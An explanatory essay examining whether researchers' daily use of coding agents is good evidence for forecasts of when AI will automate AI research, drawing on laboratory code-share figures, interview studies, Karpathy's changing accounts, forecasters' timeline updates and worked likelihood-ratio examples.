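# Personal experience with coding agents as evidence in researchers' forecasts of AI research automation

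## What is being forecast, and when experience counts as evidence

Research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, and it is "full" when the work needs no human labour. Expectations about when it will arrive differ by decades. Staff at frontier laboratories (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general models) often expect it within a few years, while many academics expect it much later. One interview study found a divide between laboratories and universities over timing.

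The two groups also work differently. Laboratory staff now hand much of their programming to coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. Anthropic says that AI models wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as part of its evidence that AI is rapidly automating AI research. Someone who sees this every day may well come to expect full automation soon. How much that experience should count as evidence depends on what is being forecast and on which parts of research an agent's user sees.

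### What a coding agent does in a working day

The following example is invented, but it shows how an ordinary task usually goes. A researcher suspects that a new training method makes a model worse at arithmetic. Her team's software tests the model only when training ends, and she wants a test every thousand steps. In three sentences, she asks a coding agent to run the arithmetic test at that interval, send the scores to the team's dashboard, and slow training by no more than 1%.

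The agent searches the team's shared code for the files that handle testing and reads them. It edits two of them, then writes and runs a short check of its changes, which fails because the dashboard expects the scores in another format. The error message goes back to the model as new input, and the agent changes the format and tries again. It then starts a small training run, measures a slowdown of 4%, moves the arithmetic test to a separate machine and measures again. After forty minutes it submits the change with a summary. The researcher reads it and notices that some of the arithmetic problems also appear in the training data, which would make the scores meaningless. She sends it back with a one-sentence correction. A colleague approves the second version, and she merges it into the code that everyone on the team runs.

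Researchers seldom do this with one agent at a time. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that in October 2026 two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once at their daily peaks, and that each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days per calendar day, about eleven times as much as in May. The correction in the example is also typical. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on its own research staff, found that over the preceding six months more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

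### Engineering work and research judgment

In the example, the agent mostly did engineering work, the part of research that involves writing code, building infrastructure and running experiments. The researcher supplied research judgment by choosing a question worth asking and seeing that one set of scores would be worthless.

OpenAI uses a finer division, taken from the research institute Epoch AI, with six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. "Build" and "run" are engineering, "decide" is judgment, and "design" and "analyse" contain some of each. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced in 2026 into these phases. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs had grown notably by August. High-level planning was a minimal fraction throughout.

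Users of coding agents mainly observe engineering, and they observe it well because they can usually tell within an hour whether the code runs. Judgment is harder to observe because it takes weeks or months to learn whether an experiment was a good choice, and if a person chose it, nobody learns what the agent would have chosen. A researcher can use agents all day for a year and collect very little evidence about the agents' judgment.

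Even within engineering, people's experience with agents depends on which tasks they work on. In its November 2026 follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run a finished model for its users. Two engineers at the same company could therefore honestly report opposite impressions. The rates cover only tasks that staff chose to delegate, and OpenAI warns that those choices may have changed over the year along with the models.

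Users do see a little of the agents' judgment. OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the staff who work on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one of them credited it with key insights, as Infobae reports. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with everything. These are only a few recollections, and it is hard to divide credit for an idea that came up in conversation. The weaknesses staff described include research judgment, experiment planning, and work that looks finished but contains serious mistakes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour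 research tasks* (2026). One researcher thought that people were still better at ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

### The standing forecasts

Several forecasts rely on a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% or 80%. A three-hour horizon means that the model succeeds at the stated rate on tasks that take a skilled person three hours. The model itself may take more or less time.

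How well this carries over to real work is disputed. In May 2026, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their 50% horizon on that work was therefore probably under three hours, even though the models were released months after Mythos Preview. The comparison is loose because the companies, models and scoring methods differ. But it fits Ramez Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks favor tidy problems over the messier ones in actual research, because a machine must be able to mark each task as passed or failed.

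OpenAI's forecast is a target with no stated probability. The Information (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set two targets on a livestream. The first was AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026, and the second was AI capable of more advanced research by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The second target is an "automated AI researcher", which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. Setting questions would require research judgment, though OpenAI still refers to human supervision.

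The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, defines some milestones by what a company would prefer. A company reaches the "automated coder" milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Human engineers could still be very useful at that point. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. OpenAI reports that when its staff were asked what they would trade to keep their agents for three months, their median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This gives a rough indication of how far away the milestone is, since it would require an answer of 100%, at least for engineers.

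In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. An automated coder would presumably arrive no later than a superhuman AI researcher. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

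Chan and colleagues are vaguer. They write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, and that readers should take seriously the possibility of even full automation within the next few years. The coauthors come from both sides of the usual divide between AI companies and academia, and include Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Hilary Greaves.

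The later dates are mostly for something broader than the automation of AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others. Between April and May 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The well-known median year of 2050 is conditional on that agreement. Someone who held both medians would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%. Superforecasters, people with strong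 records in forecasting contests, gave a median of 2047 on the same condition.

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When respondents were asked instead when all human occupations would become fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116, so the wording alone changed the forecast by 69 years. The survey predates coding agents in anything like their present form, so it doesn't show what respondents would say after a year of using them.

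These dates answer different questions, so nobody can measure the disagreement between laboratories and academics by subtracting one from another.

### Whether experience moves forecasts, and whether it should

Experience with coding agents raises a causal question and an evidential one. The causal question is whether people who use the agents would give later dates if they had never used them. They might not, because people who already expected early automation may have been more likely to join a laboratory (a selection effect), and users may also be reacting to unreleased models or their colleagues' opinions. The evidential question is how much a reasonable person should change their forecast given what a user sees. Experience could be poor evidence and still sway people a great deal, or it could be good evidence that most of them ignore.

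*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how a forecast can be derived from experience with coding agents. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead no longer rely on time horizons alone, because it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Their preferred method starts from the speed gain, meaning how many times longer the same coding tasks would have taken without AI. They subtract one from the gain, assume that the result doubles at a steady rate, and calculate when it reaches the level required for an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median guesses in August were a present gain of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required gain of 20. The gain minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the arrival of an automated coder in the spring of 2028.

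His starting value of 2 is a compromise among several sources, including a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported an average gain of 4 and a METR experiment that measured 1.2 at most, a figure METR itself thought too low. If his other two guesses stay the same, the automated coder arrives around September 2027 with a starting value of 4 and around May 2029 with a starting value of 1.2. Choosing between the survey and the experiment therefore shifts the date by about twenty months, even without any disagreement about research judgment.

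The standard tool for judging whether an experience counts as evidence is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that full research automation is either three or fifteen years away, and that a researcher gives the three-year date a 20% chance. She then observes that her agent writes most of her code. She judges that this observation had a probability of 0.9 if automation is three years away and 0.6 if it is fifteen years away.

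- The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.
- Her odds on the near date before the observation were 20 to 80, or 0.25.
- Her odds afterwards are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375 / 1.375, or about 27%.

The observation counts, but it moves her by only seven points, because it was fairly likely either way.

The 0.6 is the number most open to dispute. A sceptic might hold that agents would write most of the code by now in almost any future, and put it at 0.85, in which case the belief barely moves, to 21%. An enthusiast who puts it at 0.2 ends at 53%. They disagree about how closely engineering work and research judgment are tied. If models can become excellent at the first and stay mediocre at the second for a decade, we should expect automated coding even in the slow world. OpenAI itself gives this view some support when it notes that the tasks hardest to automate will take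 up more and more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. If the two abilities tend to rise together, automated coding would be more surprising in the slow world. Halstead reasons this way in the August update, where he treats early signs of good research judgment in models as a reason to expect automated coding sooner.

Observations of an agent's judgment could be stronger evidence. Suppose an agent repeatedly picks the experiment that works when its user would have picked another, and the probability of this is 0.3 in the near world and 0.05 in the far world. The likelihood ratio is 6, which would raise a 20% belief in the near world to 60%. Few users of coding agents can observe this, because they mostly choose the experiments themselves.

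When ten colleagues use the same model on the same code, their reports also add almost no evidence beyond the first. Once one of them reports that an agent writes most of their code, the other nine are almost certain to report the same, whichever date is right. Treating the reports as independent would multiply ten likelihood ratios of 1.5 into a ratio of about 58, wrongly raising a 20% belief to 94%.

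In the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland and colleagues changed their views because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They called this very unexpected. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and asked why anyone needed METR to believe them. A reader who already trusted those accounts would have expected roughly the same estimate under either hypothesis, so it was news mainly to people who suspected the laboratories of exaggerating.

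## Interviews and personal accounts: does using agents change forecasts?

The simplest way to learn whether coding agents changed people's forecasts is to ask them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 about how AI might automate AI research. They found a divide between researchers at laboratories and those at universities. Participants offered their own explanations for the divide, which makes the study useful for examining whether using agents changes forecasts. But none of the printed interview questions is about how much a participant uses agents, so the study cannot connect anyone's use of them with that person's forecast.

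### Who took part

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed (14%). Seven worked at frontier laboratories, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The team found seven participants by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and eight through conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and through contacts made at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study.

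Field and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sample either group randomly. Academics who publish on recursive self-improvement presumably take the idea more seriously than most academics do, which would make the gap between the groups look too small. But laboratory staff with friends in AI safety may expect faster progress than their colleagues do, which would make the gap look too large.

Only Field read the transcripts for themes, so the study has no second reader's judgement to compare. For the charts, the team gave Claude one anonymised transcript at a time and asked it to identify the participant's position, with "unsure" as an option. The example prompt in the appendix, which asks about whether laboratories would release their best models, also told Claude what kind of organisation the participant worked for. The team adapted similar prompts for the other charts. If those also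 included the type of employer, Claude may have rated an ambiguous remark as more sceptical when it came from an academic. Field and colleagues don't report testing the prompts without this information.

On the most relevant chart, laboratory researchers mostly fall under "clear path", meaning that they expect incremental improvements to lead to automated research. Academics are spread more widely, and several named major obstacles that would need conceptual breakthroughs. The four former laboratory researchers had mixed views. Not everyone fit this pattern. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, which the professor pictured as an enormous search through design choices. A PhD student doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance, but still expected AI to find significantly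 more efficient ways of pretraining within a year or two.

### From coding to research

Seventeen participants described roughly the same sequence, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more autonomously, and eventually makes discoveries. Participant 1, a laboratory researcher, gave the shortest version, saying that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" and that a little more work then makes it superhuman at research. If this is right, an agent that becomes excellent at programming has gained most of the ability to do research, and the experience of people who watch that happen is strong evidence about research automation.

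Participant 1's reasons did not come mainly from using agents, though. One was that models had recently become able to rank their own answers, which Participant 1 considered a threshold for self-improvement. Another was METR's chart of time horizons, which someone who has never used a coding agent can also read. Participant 1 assumed that horizons double every four months and guessed that a 40-hour horizon was about five doublings away, which would put it around the spring of 2027.

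The main objection to Participant 1's claim, found in fifteen transcripts, is that having good research ideas is a different skill from carrying them out. Optimists and sceptics both drew this distinction, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two participants thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can already produce as many ideas as anyone wants. The PhD student who doubted that models would produce paradigm-shifting ideas expected this difficulty to last because most research ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the few that matter.

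The same disagreement existed before coding agents were very useful. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports Epoch AI's interviews with eight researchers. All eight expected engineering to drive automation over the following five years, but they disagreed widely about the pace. Two predicted that agents would implement and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, while two expected only a modest effect on AI research. One participant called a 20–50% productivity gain an extremely optimistic upper bound.

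Owen also showed them sample tasks, such as replacing one component of a model with a more efficient version and then retraining and testing it. One participant said that a system able to do this would automate 60% of their working time, while another said it would save hours or days in a project of several months. Six of the eight doubted that AI would be able to do such tasks soon.

Experience with agents therefore cannot have created the disagreement, though it may since have widened it or shifted everyone's forecast dates. Field and colleagues conducted their interviews later, but still before December 2025, when many programmers first began having agents write most of their code.

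### Why laboratories and universities might disagree anyway

Participant 10, who used to work at a frontier laboratory, appealed most explicitly to experience. When asked about the divide, the participant attributed much of it to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". The participant said that people inside laboratories remember what models were like two and four years ago, and the arguments that progress would stop, which "just turned out to be false".

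Participant 10 was describing years of watching objections fail, which is a different kind of experience from using a coding agent. It could make someone confident even if they had never delegated any coding to an agent. It is also easy to remember selectively, because a failed objection makes a better story than a research project that quietly failed.

Some participants at laboratories gave selection as another explanation for the divide, saying that "deep believers" leave academia to join laboratories. Once hired, these people use agents all day, so agent use and forecasts of early automation would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

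More sceptical participants said that laboratories have a reason to overpromise and exaggerate what their models can do, because they depend on investors. This explains public statements better than it explains these interviews, since Field and colleagues kept participants anonymous by default, and an anonymous researcher gains little by impressing investors. Still, people can come to believe what their employer needs to be true, especially if their own wealth depends on it.

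Academics also face pressure to be skeptical. One professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Another academic said that anyone who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion risked being mocked as a crackpot, and Participant 7, who works at a laboratory, said that people in universities fear losing funding. Decades of unfulfilled promises about AI also give academics a respectable reason for caution. If these pressures are strong, part of the gap comes from academics giving later dates than their evidence warrants, and some may privately expect automation sooner than they say.

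Participants also reported that colleagues at similar institutions tend to think alike. Laboratory leaders encourage staff to discuss recursive improvement, and the staff in the study said they did so regularly. A new employee could therefore adopt a forecast of early automation from colleagues rather than from experience with agents.

All of these explanations may be partly true, and the interviews can't show how much of the gap each one accounts for. Finding out would require recording the same people's forecasts before and after they joined a laboratory, or comparing heavy and light users who do similar jobs at the same laboratory. If working at a laboratory taught people something lasting about the pace of progress, those who leave should still forecast early dates. The four former laboratory staff had mixed views, which is weak evidence against this explanation, because doubters may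 be more likely to leave and people who have left no longer see the newest models.

Colleagues who use the same model are also not independent witnesses, so their agreement adds little evidence. Suppose every pair of reports has the same correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By a standard formula, the average of n such reports carries as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With seven reports and an illustrative correlation of 0.8, this comes to 7 / 5.8, or about 1.2. Adding more colleagues hardly helps, since the total can never exceed 1/r, which here is 1.25. The same reasoning applies to academics whose doubts come from a shared history and the same reviewers.

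### Andrej Karpathy

Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, publicly described his use of agents both before and after it changed. In October 2025 he gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He had just spent a little over a month building nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step in making a small ChatGPT-like system. Agents had helped with routine parts and with a component written in a language he knew less well, but he judged them "not net useful" for the core of the project.

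Karpathy mainly complained that the agents kept treating unusual code as if it were ordinary. For example, he had written his own routine for keeping eight processors in step during training, and the models kept trying to get him to use the standard one. Patel said this mattered for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because agents seemed weakest at the kind of work that improving AI requires. Karpathy agreed, and said that Patel was "getting at why my timelines are a bit longer". This is unusually direct testimony that using agents led someone to a later forecast.

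Karpathy based his estimate of a decade mostly on evidence other than his use of agents. When Patel asked why he had not said one year or fifty, he cited some 15 years of hearing predictions about AI and seeing how they turned out. He thought the problems were difficult but solvable, and said "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me". (Fortune (2025) reported this as "at least a decade", which is firmer than his words.) Participant 10 also relied on years of watching the field but drew nearly the opposite lesson, remembering predictions that AI would stall, while Karpathy remembered predictions that it would arrive soon.

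His working habits then changed within weeks. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. He called it the biggest change to his programming in roughly two decades. In late December he posted that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and might be ten times more powerful if he learned to combine the new tools properly (reprinted in *Karpathy*, Ramblings of a Software Craftsman, 2026). By February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026). In March he said that he had typed almost no code since December (Ma, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*, 2026).

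None of these accounts includes a new date for AGI, and nothing Karpathy said in them establishes that his date moved as far as his habits did. It may not have moved much, because in October his longer timeline rested partly on agents' weakness with code that nobody had written before. His February example was a more familiar task. An agent took 30 minutes to build a video-analysis dashboard that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier, The Decoder reported in *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. Many people have built dashboards, so success with one is weak evidence of how well agents would do on nanochat, and weaker evidence that they could invent a new training method.

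In January, after the change, he still had several of his October complaints, including that models made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and that they would write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He thought anyone whose code mattered should "watch them like a hawk". Agents helped him more by letting him take on projects he would otherwise have skipped than by making him faster. So a programmer can go from writing most of the code to writing almost none while many of the agents' weaknesses remain.

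The change in December did count against one of the reasons Karpathy gave in October. He had said that agents did not work because they lacked, among other things, continual learning, the ability to remember what someone has taught them. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July podcast episode, Rob Wiblin says that as far as he could tell, there had been no progress on such obstacles when agents became useful. Either the obstacles mattered less than Karpathy thought, or they matter for other work but not for programming.

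Andrej Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026 to help launch a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). If he then forecast an early date for AI research automation, anyone surveying laboratory staff would record it as a laboratory employee's forecast, although his opinion of agents had changed months before he was hired.

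### Why a steady improvement can feel sudden

Many programmers changed their minds at about the same time as Karpathy, which Wiblin attributes to the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But he says Epoch AI's index of overall capabilities, which combines about 40 benchmarks, had been rising at a roughly constant rate since September 2024. He argues that programmers changed their minds because the chance of a mistake at each step had fallen until delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it themselves.

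Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. If a task has 100 steps and fails when any one goes wrong, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time. At 99.8% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. A user would find the first agent a nuisance but could work with the second as they would with a colleague. These numbers are only illustrative, because real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes.

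Someone in this position has learned that agents are now reliable enough for a certain kind of work, but not necessarily that progress is speeding up. If they were already following the index, they should change their forecast less than the experience would suggest. Thousands of programmers who report the same surprise in the same month are also mostly describing one model. Their reports do show that the model can handle a wide range of software, which a single user could not have known.

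Personal experience inside a laboratory can also make forecasts later. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes a senior employee of an AI company whose expected date for AGI became later during 2025. Models trained on mathematics and coding had improved greatly at both, but not much at messier tasks such as organising an event. The employee had considered that wider improvement one plausible route to very fast progress. This is a single second-hand anecdote, but if laboratory staff believed in early dates only because of who chooses to work there and who pays them, we would not expect disappointing results to change their minds.

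### Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later and then earlier over the same period. His median for AGI was 2027 when his group, the AI Futures Project, began writing *AI 2027*, and 2028 by the time it was published in April 2025. The group's forecasts moved later still during the year, and newspapers covered the change so inaccurately that the group published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder earlier by more than a year.

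One reason for the later dates was a correction to the group's model. Wiblin reports that the first version didn't account for improvements becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out, and that including this added one to two years. Another reason was METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools while believing they worked faster. The trial most clearly influenced Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland, who moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, citing both the slowdown and corrections to the model. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo was still using METR's results in August 2026. He took the lowest estimate from a newer experiment, 1.04, as roughly the smallest plausible value for the speed gain at that time.

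Neither man bases his forecast much on what agents do for him personally. Both draw on other people's experience through surveys and trials, and they discount that experience when a trial suggests that users misjudge their own speed. This probably makes them less susceptible to the excitement of a good week with a new model, but any flaws in the surveys and trials carry over into their forecasts.

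In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, also moved his forecast later. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. His main reason was that he doubted models would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, because the length of tasks they can complete at that reliability would have to double every 96 days.

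Agents' actual capabilities played a larger part in a later post, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Its author had expected the 50% time horizon on large, easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It now seemed to be about twenty times as long, and possibly more than a hundred. The author changed the forecast both because AI was closer to several milestones than expected and because useful agents would themselves speed up research.

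Greenblatt's account is better evidence of a forecast responding to agents' performance than most personal accounts, because Greenblatt had a numerical expectation beforehand and could say how wrong it was. The account covers only tasks that are easy to check. In an earlier post, Greenblatt had already thought there was likely to be a substantial gap between completing month-long tasks and automating research engineering, and choosing what to research is a further step.

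### How lived experience shapes expectations in economics

Economists have studied a similar question with far more data. *Learning from Inflation Experiences* (Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel, 2016) used 57 years of answers to the University of Michigan's consumer survey to test whether people's inflation forecasts depend on the inflation they have lived through. It found that people give extra weight to inflation from their own lifetimes. Younger people also react more strongly to a recent inflation surprise, because recent years make up more of their experience. Young and old therefore disagreed substantially in the 1970s, when inflation was volatile.

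The comparison between age groups makes the result persuasive. Everyone who answered the survey in a given month could read the same published statistics, so public information cannot explain why younger and older respondents gave different forecasts. Expertise does not seem to remove the effect either. In later work with Zhen Yan, Malmendier and Nagel found that the inflation members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee had lived through helped to predict their votes and inflation projections.

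By analogy, we should expect people who work with coding agents every day to give that experience more weight in their forecasts than they would give the same facts in a report. But the analogy has serious limits. Researchers choose whether to join a laboratory and how much to use agents, whereas nobody chooses when to be born, so comparing users with non-users would mix the effect of experience with the effect of selection. Data on past inflation are also public, so it is hard to justify giving extra weight to the years one has lived through, but laboratory staff see unreleased models and internal results that outsiders do not, and giving those some extra weight may be reasonable. Finally, consumers use their experience of inflation to forecast inflation, while users of coding agents see mostly engineering and are forecasting the automation of research as a whole.

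If the analogy holds, researchers whose whole careers fall within the recent period of fast progress should forecast earlier dates than colleagues who remember slower decades, even when both groups work at the same laboratory with the same agents. Field and colleagues list every current laboratory participant only as a "research scientist", without age or seniority, so their interviews cannot show whether this is true.

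## Laboratory records: the share of code written by models

Personal accounts come from a few people, who rely on memory and choose what to tell. Laboratories also have records of the changes to their code, and some use them to calculate the share of new or merged code that a model wrote. This share covers the whole company, including staff who never post about their work. People who argue that AI is already automating research often cite this figure, as Chan and colleagues did.

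### What Anthropic and Google count

The best-documented figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay about the company's own use of AI. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025.

Anthropic attributes 80% of the lines merged to production to Claude. Its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and the remainder includes files that ordinary software generated automatically, so people probably typed well under 20% of the total. Anthropic's leaders have also said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, but that figure is an estimate and also covers scripts and experimental code. The Next Web used the first figure in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its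 own code*, while The Decoder's headline said over 90%. Whether Dario Amodei's 2025 prediction about the share of code came true at Anthropic depends on which figure is used.

Anthropic used the narrower definition in its measurement, but the wider one may be better for a question about research, because researchers write many scripts that they run once and throw away.

Google's figures cover new code that AI generates and engineers then approve. OpenAI's reports on its research staff use other measures, such as the hours its agents work and the fraction of tasks they finish without help.

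| Company and date | Share | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before February 2025 | Low single digits | Lines merged to production and attributed to Claude |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | The same |
| Anthropic's leaders, 2026 | 90% or more | An estimate that includes scripts and experimental code |
| Google, October 2024 | Over 25% | New code |
| Google, early 2026 | 50% | New code |
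| Google, later in 2026 | 75% | New code |

Each company calculates its own share, and nobody outside appears to have published a check. Comparing companies is also risky because an autocomplete suggestion that an engineer accepts and a line that an agent writes unsupervised can both count as AI-generated, although the second involves much more delegation.

Google's three figures rise in equal steps of 25 points, but equal steps in a share can reflect very unequal changes. If its engineers wrote the same amount of code by hand throughout, total output would have been 1.33 times the hand-written amount at 25%, 2 times at 50% and 4 times at 75%. It would be 5 times at 80% and 10 times at 90%. If total output instead never changed, engineers would have gone from writing three quarters of it by hand to writing one quarter. The share is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether a company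 is producing more code or its engineers are just typing less.

### Why a share of code is not a share of work

The share of code written by models can overstate how much of the work they do, partly because they may write longer code than engineers. If an engineer and a model each write a feature that takes equal effort and 100 lines, the model's share is 50%. If the model writes 400 lines instead, its share rises to 80%, although it has done no more of the work. Karpathy's complaint about needlessly long code suggests that this is a real concern.

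Line counts can also miss difficult work by an agent. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Changing a flag might add only one line to the count, but the work took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

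The time an agent saves depends heavily on how long people spend directing it. An engineer who spends 12 hours a week writing code might hand 80% of it to an agent. For simplicity, this example assumes that every line takes her equally long to write.

- The code she hands over would have taken her 9.6 hours.
- She writes the remaining 20% herself, in 2.4 hours.
- Directing the agent and reviewing its code takes half as long as writing that code would have taken, or 4.8 hours.
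- Her coding now takes 2.4 + 4.8 = 7.2 hours.

She therefore codes 12 / 7.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. She writes a fifth of the code herself, but that would make her five times as fast only if directing and reviewing took no time.

More generally, let *s* be the share of code she hands over and *r* the time she spends directing and reviewing, as a fraction of the time she would have taken to write the same code. Her speed gain is 1 / (1 − *s* + *sr*). With *s* at 80%, the gain is about 3.6 if *r* is 0.1 and 1.7 if *r* is 0.5. If *r* is 1, she gains nothing, and above that the agent slows her down. Even if she handed over all her code, an *r* of 0.5 would limit her gain to 2. Her speed gain can't be calculated from published shares of code alone, because they give *s* but not *r*.

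Engineers also tend to hand over the easy parts first. If the 80% of lines the engineer delegates used to take only half of her 12 hours, she still spends 6 hours on the difficult lines and 3 on directing and reviewing. That totals 9 hours, so her speedup falls to a factor of 1.3.

Coding is also only part of her job. In the first version of the example, the code she hands over used to take up 24% of her 40-hour week. She spends another 28 hours reading, meeting colleagues, choosing experiments and working out what the results mean, and the share of code doesn't include any of this. The gap between the share of code and the share of working hours would be even larger for researchers who write less code than she does.

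Anthropic gives some indirect evidence about *r*. It says human review of code has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown, which suggests that reviewing takes substantial time. But its staff have been correcting Claude or taking over from it less and less often for a year. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude clearly succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions, and Anthropic warns that changes in what people ask for can move the rate in the short term.

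Automating the review would also lower *r*. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic estimates from a retrospective test that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. It would presumably have missed most of the rest, so a company that cut human review in proportion to the code it now automates could later lose some of the time it saved to repairs.

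### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also publishes the amount of code each engineer merges. This amount stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

The baseline isn't entirely clear, because the essay's introduction compares today's output with 2021–2025, while the detailed discussion compares it with 2024. Output rose during 2025, so the 2021–2025 average should be higher than the 2024 level. The multiple measured against that average should therefore be smaller, though rounding may hide the difference.

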